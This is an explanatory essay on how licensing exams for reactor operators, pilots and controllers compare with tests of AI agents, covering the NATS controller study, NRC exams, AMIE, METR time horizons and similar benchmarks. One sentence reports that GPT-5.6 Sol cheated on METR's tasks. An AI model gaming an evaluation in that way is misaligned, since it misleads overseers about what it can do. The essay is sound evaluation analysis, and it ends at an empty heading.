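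An AI agent resembles both a human candidate and a piece of equipment, so neither set of testing rules is enough by itself. Like a candidate, it does the operator's work, and it may do well only because it has seen the material before. It is also an engineered product that a developer can alter overnight and copy a thousand times.

Suppose the night agent releases the reserved vials during a test. The developer rewrites its instructions, and the agent then passes the same scenario. If designers had moved a badly placed gauge, rerunning the same scenario would give reasonable evidence that the change worked, but the agent's new instructions may cover only the case it failed. The hospital should allow the repair, as it would for equipment, and then test the agent on unseen scenarios, as the NRC does with a candidate who retakes the examination.

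An operator's licence belongs to one person, whose abilities don't usually change much from week to week, whereas an agent's result can be out of date as soon as its developer changes the model or the harness. But testers can run an agent hundreds of times from exactly the same starting state, which they could never do with a crew. They need that extra evidence because an agent's misunderstanding of a procedure is likely to appear at every hospital that uses the same version, while a human operator's may be hers alone.

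### How pilots are tested

Aviation also tests people on single tasks and in crew scenarios. For a pilot's certificate, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires a practical test with an oral part and a flight. The applicant must perform set manoeuvres within published tolerances. In a steep turn, for example, a private pilot must stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude and 10 knots of the chosen speed. The examiner also simulates emergencies such as an engine failure. An applicant who fails any area fails the whole test, whereas a reactor operator can fail three tasks in the walkthrough and still pass it.

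The reactor crew's scenarios have more in common with *line-oriented flight training*. A full airline crew flies a complete trip in a simulator, from the paperwork before departure to the landing. An instructor introduces bad weather or a technical fault and plays the people on the radio, but doesn't interrupt to correct mistakes. The crew deals with the consequences of its decisions and discusses them with the instructor afterwards. The flight isn't a pass-or-fail test, but airlines can use a separate exercise, the *line operational evaluation*, to grade a crew in the same kind of simulated flight.

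Crews train on different scenarios from the ones they are graded on, so they can make mistakes and learn from them without using up the graded scenarios. A developer who improves an agent on a set of scenarios and then reports its score on the same set has used up those scenarios before grading.

### What else a licence rests on

The operating test would be weak evidence by itself. If a candidate had an independent 80% chance of completing each walkthrough task, she would complete at least 12 of the 15 about 65% of the time. With a 90% chance per task, that rises to 94%, and with a 60% chance it falls to 9%. The walkthrough can therefore separate strong candidates from weak ones, but it can't show that someone is highly reliable. The simulator scenarios are more demanding, but there are only two or three of them.

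The NRC therefore also requires a reactor operator to take a written examination of up to six hours and score at least 80%, without rounding up. She has to pass every part of the examination, so an excellent simulator performance can't make up for a poor written paper. Exam writers avoid using the same material in the written and operating tests, so together the two cover more of the job.

The NRC plans for training classes that typically last up to eighteen months, and it checks applicants' training and experience before admitting them to the examination. Trainees also spend time in the control room as an extra person on shift. Federal regulations require them to have made at least five significant changes to a reactor's power or reactivity, either at the plant or on a suitable simulator. During this period, experienced operators can see how trainees behave on ordinary days without staged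 emergencies, which an examination can't show.

A physician must also certify that the applicant is medically fit, and the regulations require a new medical examination every two years. These requirements are meant to reduce the risk that an operator will be unable to do the job when needed. An agent can also become unavailable, so the hospital would need to know who takes over if the company that runs the model has an outage at 03:00.

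Operators also have to keep their skills up to date. Federal regulations require them to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep a licence active. They follow a continuing *requalification* programme with an operating test every year, and the licence expires after six years unless they renew it. When the NRC conducts a requalification examination itself, it normally uses five single tasks and two scenarios of about an hour each. In those scenarios it assesses the crew as well as each individual, and uses critical tasks to judge the crew's performance.

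A new agent usually has no comparable record where it will work. The hospital could build one by having the agent propose every order for several months while a clerk approves or corrects each one. The corrections would show how the agent handles ordinary nights, including situations that no scenario author thought of. The hospital could also requalify the agent, as human operators are requalified, by testing it on a shorter set of unseen scenarios at regular intervals and on another set whenever the developer changes the model, the harness or the tools.

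## AI agents put through an operator's examination

Air traffic control already has an examination for new controllers, whereas a hospital that wants to examine a supply agent has to design its own. NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, trains new controllers on a simulator course that follows the national regulator's requirements. In 2025, two AI agents took an adapted version of the course's examination. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe how they adapted the course and examination for machines and how the agents performed.

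*Hawk* follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and instructors. *Falcon* treats the traffic as an optimisation problem. It proposes a path for each aircraft, then keeps adjusting the paths in search of a safe and efficient set. Neither agent is a language model, so the results can't show how one would do as a controller, though they illustrate what examiners can learn about a machine from an examination meant for humans.

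### The course and its examination

The course lasts five months and covers the control of aircraft flying between airports. Trainees study law, weather, aircraft performance and radio procedure in a classroom, and work through about 30 practice exercises on a simulator with an instructor's guidance. The simulated traffic crosses Medway, an invented sector of airspace, and a member of staff plays the pilots on the radio. Trainees who pass go on to more advanced training, so an agent with a perfect result would still be far from qualifying for a controller's licence.

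The researchers rebuilt the exercises in their own simulator, BluebirdDT. The agents could run the practice exercises at will, and instructors commented on their performance much as they would on a trainee's. The examination exercises stayed hidden from the agents, as they do from human candidates.

Each agent took three thirty-minute exercises. An instructor watched each exercise and wrote a report, grading every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor then considered the three reports together and judged each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass, and no fixed score guarantees a pass. An assessor will usually forgive a small, isolated error, but a repeated error or a flaw in technique can fail a candidate.

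Trainees must master six competencies, but the agents were tested on only four: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. Carvell and colleagues left out communication and human factors, such as a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes. They settled the details in 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, aiming to keep as much of the examination as possible while dropping tasks that would complicate an agent's design without testing its control of traffic.

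Some of these omissions made the job easier. The agents sent typed commands from a fixed list, so no pilot could mishear them. They could instruct several aircraft at once, whereas a human controller has to speak to them one at a time. The simulator updated the flight records for the agents and supplied the agreements with neighbouring sectors about where and at what height each aircraft would leave the sector.

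Other researchers have tested radio communication by itself. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), a language model plays the controller in a transcript of a light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay. It receives the pilot's 36 radio calls one at a time, and the researchers score its replies against those of the real controller. The pilot's calls stay the same regardless of the model's replies, so the pilot never acts on a wrong instruction.

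Carvell and colleagues also had to show that their copies of the exercises presented the same problems as the originals. Exercise designers arrange conflicts between aircraft by hand, and if an aircraft climbs slightly too fast in the copy, the planned conflict might not occur. The researchers gave BluebirdDT the instructions from recorded trainee sessions, at the same times, and compared the flight paths. Instructors suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically would be unlikely to change the conflicts. Every aircraft in one examination exercise stayed within these limits, as did 97.9% and 92.1% in the other two. The researchers checked the rest individually for conflicts that had appeared or vanished.

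The average errors were much smaller, at most about a quarter of a mile and 37 feet. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports average errors well within the same limits for all 31 practice exercises. This is good evidence that the agents faced the intended traffic. The evidence applies only to the kinds of instruction that the agents use, because the comparison left out aircraft that had received other kinds. The comparison was also between two simulators. Pepper and colleagues note that a full safety evaluation would include rare events such as radio failures, which they leave to future work.

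### Keeping aircraft apart and making sure of it

Neither agent passed in January 2025. The developers then revised Hawk, which took the examination again in August.

| Competency | Hawk, January | Falcon, January | Hawk, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
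| Coordination | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Communication | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Human factors | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Falcon did well in coordination because its developers had required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Its solutions looked less like the techniques that NATS teaches, since it tended to produce highly optimised paths rather than orderly, repeatable ones.

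The assessor's comments explain much of Hawk's improvement. In January, three aircraft left the sector at the wrong height, one so far off that it affected two other sectors. In August, every aircraft reached the agreed height. The assessor also criticised Hawk in January for short-term plans that didn't always account for the wider traffic. Hawk's developers changed its rules so that it would identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance, and the assessor noticed the difference.

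Hawk never broke the course's separation minimum, which requires aircraft to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. But controllers must also *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that will keep the aircraft apart even if no further instruction arrives. Suppose one aircraft is climbing towards the path of another. If the controller clears it only to a level 1,000 feet below the other, the two are safe even if the radio fails. If she clears it to climb through the other's level and plans to turn it away in two minutes, they are safe only if she remembers, the pilot hears her and the aircraft turns in time.

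The assessor's summary for Hawk lists one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. Carvell and colleagues do not say when the assessor made this comment, but Hawk's safety was unsatisfactory in both rounds. Falcon had the same weakness. It had no loss of separation in any exercise, but it failed to ensure safety in several situations.

A program that counted losses of separation would have given both agents full marks. The instructors noticed more because they judged each instruction by what could have happened as well as by what did happen. This matters especially in a short simulation, where the radio always works and a risky instruction may lead to the same result as a safe one.

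Rules-based agents may be prone to this fault. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, explain that such agents generally assume a standard manoeuvre will be safe in a familiar situation. In heavy traffic, the manoeuvre may solve one conflict and create a worse one further on. Their agent, Mallard, simulates every plan under different winds and with slow pilot responses before it gives an instruction. It also checks what would happen if every aircraft continued for fifteen minutes without hearing from the controller. This check is close to the instructors' definition of ensured separation. Mallard has had only preliminary tests in simplified scenarios, and it works in airspace with fixed lanes, so it has fewer choices to make than Hawk had.

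Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk's August result as "close to a passing grade" because it was satisfactory in three of the four competencies. That seems generous, since the examination doesn't let good planning make up for poor safety, and the other competencies exist to support safety. The result does show that written comments from examiners can help developers improve an agent quickly, which was one of the study's main aims.

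### How well the instructors agreed

To test how much the grades depended on the instructor, Carvell and colleagues showed instructors replays of 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors graded each run. The mean *Spearman's rho* was 0.59. This measure compares how two instructors rank the same runs, and is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. *Kendall's W*, which measures the whole group's agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64.

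The researchers conclude that the instructors agreed strongly with one another and scored agents as consistently as trainees. To check this, the researchers shuffled the scores at random many times and found clearly lower agreement in the shuffled scores.

The evidence for strong agreement is weaker than it looks. The two statistics are nearly the same piece of information, since W follows from the mean rho. For m instructors who give no tied ranks:

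W = (1 + (m − 1) × mean rho) / m

With seven instructors and a mean rho of 0.59, W is 0.65. It would still be 0.14 if their rankings were unrelated. The shuffling rules out chance as the explanation for the agreement, but an examination needs agreement well beyond chance. A rho of 0.59 means that one instructor's ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in another's (0.59² = 0.35), which most people would call moderate agreement.

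The correlation may still make the instructors look more divided than they were. If most runs earn one of the top two grades, a few one-grade differences can change their ranking. Carvell and colleagues also found that individual scores clustered around the most common score for each run, although some clustering is inevitable. But a single grade can matter in this examination, because the college expects trainees to earn mostly full marks and the assessor examines anything less.

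NATS could get more consistent grades by having several instructors watch each run. If one instructor's grades have a reliability of 0.59, the average of three instructors' grades would have a reliability of about 0.81, by the usual formula for pooled ratings. The study didn't measure whether two assessors would reach the same final pass-or-fail verdict. But Hawk's verdicts have some independent support, because the reports mention events that anyone can check, such as the three aircraft at the wrong height.

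### The reactor operator's written paper

The test of language models that comes closest to a reactor operator's examination covers only written questions. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) used the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which the NRC gave until 2021 and which covers reactor physics, thermodynamics and plant components. Each exam has 50 four-option questions, and candidates need 80% to pass. The study used all fourteen exams from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, seven for each of the two main types of US reactor.

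They tested one model, Gemma 4 31B, which accepts both text and images. It is small enough to run on a single workstation, and they chose it partly because nuclear companies often can't send plant documents to an outside AI provider. The results therefore don't show how the strongest models would do.

Without any preparation, Gemma answered 51.9% of the questions correctly and passed none of the fourteen papers. Giving it relevant passages from engineering handbooks raised its score to between 62% and 65%, but it still passed none. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 questions from the NRC's public question banks, each with a worked explanation from a stronger model. With this training and the handbook passages, it answered 79.8% correctly and passed eight papers.

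Eight passes in fourteen papers is consistent with a model whose accuracy is almost exactly at the pass mark. A candidate with a true accuracy of 79.8% would pass a fifty-question paper about 57% of the time, depending on the luck of the questions, which comes to about eight passes in fourteen. Hwang and colleagues say that nobody would call a person with this record reliably qualified.

A better score would still leave most of the job untested. The paper has no questions about a particular plant's systems, operating limits or emergency procedures. The questions are multiple choice, so a right answer earns full credit even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. The candidate also doesn't have to notice what has happened, as she must in an alternate path task, because the question describes it. A pass therefore doesn't show that she would look at the instruments, act in time or stop when a procedure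 required it.

### A medical examination with patients to talk to

A medical study compared an AI agent with people more directly. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Google's experimental system AMIE and ten qualified primary care physicians an *Objective Structured Clinical Examination* (OSCE) by video call. Medical schools often use this exam, in which examiners grade what candidates do as they see a series of patients played by actors.

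AMIE is built on language models. One part talks to the patient, a second keeps track of the diagnosis and what to ask next, and a third watches and listens for physical signs. Fifteen actors played patients in 100 scenarios, and twenty other physicians graded the consultations. Each scenario had its own 20-point list of what a good consultation should include.

AMIE earned 83% of the points and the physicians 68%. It put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, and the physicians did in 77%. The largest difference was in observing and examining the patient, where AMIE scored 74% and the physicians 47%. Nagda and colleagues note that the physicians often relied on questions instead of guiding patients through an examination on camera, perhaps because they normally examine people in person. AMIE earned points by asking for more of these examinations, but it isn't clear how many would have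 helped a real patient.

The study compared AMIE with physicians but had no pass mark, so it was not a licence examination. Unlike in ordinary practice, the physicians had to turn their cameras off to match AMIE, which has no face. AMIE's synthetic voice could also reveal which consultations were its own. Google's parent company funded the study, and most of the researchers work for Google. However, an independent panel did the grading and the difference in scores was large, so it is reasonable to conclude that AMIE can outscore practising physicians on this examination. Nagda and colleagues say that AMIE is not ready for real patients.

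### From passing to trust

An agent will probably pass some operator's examination outright before long. Its developer could then argue that the examination is good enough for people, so an agent that passes it should have the trust that a person gets. This is an appealing argument because it holds both to the same standard. But a person's pass is good evidence only because several other things are usually true of her, and the argument needs them to be true of the agent too:

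1. The test is a fair sample of the job.
2. A candidate with the tested abilities also has the untested abilities that the job requires.
3. The candidate had not seen the test material before.
4. The candidate stays the same after the test.
5. The failures of different operators are largely independent.

Three thirty-minute exercises cover only a small part of a controller's work, even at a basic level. Instructors chose them to expose the mistakes that human trainees make, and AI agents may make different ones. The agents' version also left out the radio, negotiation with neighbouring sectors and most of the other ways controllers depend on people.

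The developer can fairly reply that a machine can take a much bigger test. BluebirdDT runs a single sector at about fifty times normal speed, so a thousand half-hour exercises would take about ten hours if the agent could keep up. Programs could check all of them for signs of unsafe control, and instructors could grade a selection. This would give far more evidence about ordinary traffic than any trainee provides. But running more exercises wouldn't make up for what they leave out, so without a radio they would still give no evidence about misheard instructions.

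**Untested abilities.** Examiners never test most of the abilities they rely on. After seeing a trainee sort out a difficult conflict, an examiner can assume that the trainee would also notice smoke in the control room or realise that a pilot sounded confused, because people who can do the hard parts of a job can nearly always do these things. This may not be true of an AI agent.

AMIE's examination result alone gave little reason to expect some of its failures. It outscored the physicians, but the actors could show only signs that people can imitate. In separate automated checks with video and audio clips, AMIE scored 3% on recognising nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes, and 24% on tremor. It also sometimes perceived a problem, such as poor sound quality, and did nothing about it.

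Preparing for a test can improve one ability without improving another. Before training, Gemma correctly answered 265 of the 561 text-only questions and 97 of the 136 questions with a diagram. After training, and without the handbook passages, it correctly answered 438 of the text-only questions but only 89 of those with a diagram. The loss of eight questions could be chance, but the training clearly didn't improve both skills. This difference isn't visible in the total score, which rose by almost 24 percentage points.

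The best reply is that testers can list what the job requires, including abilities that examiners of people take for granted, and test each one instead of assuming it, as Nagda and colleagues did for physical signs. This approach is sound and probably the only practical one, but the people who write the list may not think of an ability that they have never seen anyone lack.

Language models learn from public text, which may include the examination. Each of the NRC's fundamentals papers took 40 of its 50 questions directly from public banks. Hwang and colleagues found exact copies of 573 of their 700 questions in those banks and removed the copies from the training material. Another 93 questions resembled ones still in the training material, but excluding those 93 from the results changed the accuracy only from 79.77% to 79.80%. Gemma's poor score before training also suggests that it hadn't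 memorised the banks.

The developer could add that human candidates study the same question banks, and that an operator ought to have read the plant's procedures. This is a good reply for tests of knowledge, because it doesn't matter how a controller learned the minimum separation as long as she knows it. The reply is weaker for scenarios, which are meant to show what a candidate does when she doesn't know what is coming.

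The air traffic study protected its scenarios well in the first round, since NATS doesn't publish them. But Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three examination exercises, so Hawk probably took the same ones in the second round, in August, as it had in January. Between the rounds, its developers read the assessor's reports and changed its rules in response. Hawk may have become a better controller overall, or its new rules may suit those exercises in particular. A third round with new exercises would help show which. The NRC has a similar safeguard, requiring new questions when a candidate retakes its test.

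An update can make an agent's pass out of date. Hawk changed enough in the seven months between its January and August tests to turn three unsatisfactory verdicts into satisfactory ones, so strictly speaking the two sets of results belong to different candidates. An update could just as easily turn a satisfactory verdict into an unsatisfactory one.

An agent can also change less over time than any person. If the hospital keeps one version of the model and harness, that version won't get tired, forget its training or grow careless. But requalifying the agent after every update would take a steady supply of unseen scenarios and expert graders. The hospital could run automatic checks after small changes and save the full examination for larger ones, although it may be hard to tell in advance which changes are small.

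Even an unchanged agent may not perform the same way twice. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on emergencies in two types of light aircraft. The models read instruments and set switches in a simulated cockpit while an imagined colleague flew the plane. They had to complete the whole procedure from the aircraft's handbook without any unsafe action and, unlike real pilots, without a checklist. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs but succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of the 73 tasks. Models often left out a step that they had carried out in another attempt at the same task. So keeping the same version of an agent preserves its average performance, but whether it handles a particular emergency correctly still depends partly on chance.

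**Shared failures.** Suppose that 1% of supply clerks misunderstand the rule about reserved vials, and that a shortage strikes 1,000 hospitals on the same night. About ten hospitals will make the mistake, and there will almost never be more than twenty. Now suppose that all 1,000 use copies of one agent, which has a 1% chance of misunderstanding the rule. The expected number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no hospital makes the mistake and a 1% chance that all of them do.

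Copies of an agent also make poor checks on one another. If two clerks each have an independent 1% chance of missing an error, both will miss it once in 10,000 times. If two copies each have a 1% chance of missing it because of the same misunderstanding, both will miss it once in 100 times, and the second copy adds nothing. An examination that wrongly passes an agent also lets every copy go to work, whereas wrongly passing a controller lets in only one unfit person. An agent meant for 1,000 hospitals should therefore face a stricter test than a clerk meant for one.

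An important advantage of identical copies is that people can learn about all of them at once. After one night at 1,000 hospitals, the agent has as much experience as a clerk would get in several years, and a repair for a fault found at one hospital can protect the rest by morning. This works well for faults that appear at scattered hospitals, but it can't help when the same rare event reaches every hospital before anyone has seen the fault.

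How often copies of a model fail together depends on why they fail. Yuan and colleagues studied 557 failed runs by four of their models. They attributed 54% to inconsistency, such as a model skipping a step for no visible reason after performing it in another run. A second copy might well catch such a slip. But in 39% of the failed runs, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook, and copies with the same mistaken belief are likely to make the same mistake.

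Buying the second agent from a different company may not solve this. Some mistaken reasons appeared in at least three of the four models, because they were sensible as general knowledge but wrong for that particular aircraft. These shared reasons occurred mostly in four kinds of emergency. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not one of the four models, succeeded in 40% of its runs on those emergencies, compared with 80% on other tasks that the weakest models had found equally hard. Stronger models may therefore still make some of the same mistakes as weaker ones.

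A better check would fail for different reasons than the agent does. At the supply desk, the check could be a clerk who knows the local rules, or a simple program that refuses to release the last ten vials without the pharmacist's approval. The hospitals could also limit the damage from a bad update by trying each new version at a few desks first.

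## Human performance as a yardstick

The two air traffic agents had to satisfy an assessor who knew what competent control looks like. Most tests of AI agents have no assessor and no pass mark. Instead, their designers measure how well people do the same tasks and report the result beside the agent's score. The meaning of this *human baseline* depends on who was tested and what was measured, so it can't simply be treated as a pass mark.

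The hospital could measure the performance of a clerk at its supply desk in at least four ways: the share of orders she handles correctly (her success rate), the time she takes, a pharmacist's grade for her handover note, or the cost of her shift. Suppose an agent answers each order in ten seconds at a twentieth of her cost, but gets 80% of orders right where she gets 90%. The agent is faster and cheaper, but the wards receive twice as many wrong orders.

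### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though people often think it means an agent can work alone for that long. When agents succeed at a task, they are usually several times faster than a skilled person.

To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as quickly as possible (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian (2026). METR then takes the geometric mean of the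 successful times, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4).

Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task and fits a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and H is the agent's 50% horizon, then:

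ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(H / t)

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and β sets how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from four to eight. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

In December 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at 27 minutes and 1 to 1 at 289 minutes, which is 3.42 doublings longer, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third. An eight-hour task is another 0.73 of a doubling longer, which lowers the odds to about 0.74 to 1, or a 43% chance of success.

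| Time the task takes a person | Success predicted by the curve |
|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 98% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The table illustrates the calculation and is not a current measurement of the model. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose to 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

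The success rate falls more gradually with task length than the word "horizon" suggests. By this calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 fails nearly three in ten one-hour tasks but still completes a third of 16-hour tasks. An airline that needs 98% reliability could use it only for tasks of up to 22 seconds, though that figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

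As on MacAgentBench, failures cluster in particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. They fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, and it predicted held-out results better than the standard curve did. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take thirty. Beyond thirty minutes, difficulty rose steadily again. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 falls at the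 end of the flat stretch, so its success rate may drop more steeply on longer tasks than the table implies.

### What the hours are based on

METR has few measured human times for long tasks, because these tasks are expensive to time and people often fail them. Its January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had usable human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Across all 228 tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% relied on an expert's estimate because METR had no valid human measurement.

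These gaps matter more as agents improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure above 16 hours. That was the last point on the chart in its original form. A month later, METR could not produce a robust estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated.

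In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that call for judgement and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, though these times are also estimates. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

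METR treats failed attempts by people and agents differently. Suppose four engineers attempt a task, two finish in about eight hours, and the other two give up. METR records the task as eight hours long. An agent that succeeds in three of six runs matches the engineers' success rate, but METR counts the agent's failures and leaves out the engineers'. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for failed human attempts raised agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

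Witkin objects more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that it timed a very small, biased sample of people from its own circles. If the sample was unusually fast or slow, every horizon would shift. ErnestScribbler estimates that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of five hours could really be about two hours or eleven and a half. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. Witkin's objection to the sample therefore casts more doubt on the length of the horizons than on the rate of progress. The rate would also be in doubt if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

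### Work that a client would accept

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures agents by the quality of the finished product. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural plans, video, audio and reports. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files and a budget of up to $30, and has to deliver the finished work.

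Three trained reviewers compare each of the agent's products with the freelancer's. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work passes.

At the index's launch, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. A later leaderboard, which includes models up to Claude Fable 5, ranks that model first at 15.80%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.33% and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness at 6.25%. The top pass rate has therefore risen about sixfold. In an analysis of failed projects, reviewers found amateurish work in 45.6% and incomplete work in 35.7%.

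Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, close to the median length of an RLI project, but its automation rate on RLI was 4.17%. The difference in harness may explain a little of this gap. The kind of work probably explains more, since METR's tasks are mostly programming and many RLI projects require judging how something looks or sounds. The grading also differs. METR's tasks have clear goals that a program can check, and METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. Human completion time is therefore a poor predictor of an agent's success unless the task and the grading are similar too.

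The index's human baseline also has a limitation. Scale AI started with 550 projects and kept those that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality, so the freelancers' success rate is 100% by construction. The automation rate doesn't show how often a second freelancer with the same brief would match the first. If only 70% did, an agent at 15.80% would still be far behind, but it should be compared with 70% rather than 100%. The test also requires work to be both acceptable to a client and at least as good as the freelancer's, so an agent would fail if its logo were slightly worse, even though a client might happily accept it.

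Agents can also be compared with people on cost. METR's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours on each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

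The cost of human work in this comparison is very uncertain, as METR stresses. It comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimate of the work behind each improvement. The assumed hourly rate matters just as much. If METR had assumed $75 an hour, human work would have cost less and the agents' horizons would have been shorter, even though neither people nor agents would have worked differently.

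### Who the people were

UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, published a test on which people did surprisingly badly. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) has 136 simple tasks, such as picking a date from a calendar, and 90 complex ones, such as copying records between systems or filing an expense report. Some of the complex tasks used imitations of business applications from companies such as Salesforce, SAP and Workday. The people who took the test had never used the applications.

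| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People new to the applications | 97.9% | 61.2% |
| Best agent (UiPath's own, with GPT-5) | 84.8% | 19.4% |
| Weakest agent (Claude Computer Use 4.0) | 66.7% | 9.5% |

The 61.2% figure is a little high because it is an unweighted average of seven groups of tasks. One small group, on which people scored 100%, counts as much as a group five times its size. Weighted by the number of tasks, the rate is about 58%.

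Cristescu and colleagues call the human score of 61.2% a realistic ceiling for current AI systems in this kind of work, but their explanation of the human failures doesn't support that. Some people misread long instructions or got lost in unfamiliar software. Others made typing errors in JSON, a strict data format that they had to write by hand and that few office clerks see. Some tasks took more than 150 steps, and a single mistake failed the whole attempt. An experienced SAP user would avoid many of these problems, and an agent has no trouble with JSON. The figure measures how newcomers did on their first day, and both trained people and better agents could exceed it.

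Cristescu and colleagues also cite WorkArena++, another test of office software, in which people succeeded on 93.9% of tasks after minimal training. The tasks were different, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 61.2% and 93.9% to training. But if an agent scored 65% on the complex tasks in UI-CUBE, its developer could truthfully claim that it outperformed humans, while a company whose staff use these applications daily might find it useless.

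METR's professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the project. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. An employee who already knows the code may be much faster. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the difference at up to tenfold, so a task that METR counts as five hours might take such an employee half an hour.

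Naam compares the horizons with what AI companies report about their own work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear assignments and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 80% horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability are 41 and 33 times as long. Even a tenfold difference in people's speed would not close these gaps. Real assignments are also vaguer and more entangled with other work than test tasks, and the extrapolation may be wrong.

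The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved.

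Some testers use their own employees as the comparison group. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its staff, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of AI capability.

### One agent, several verdicts

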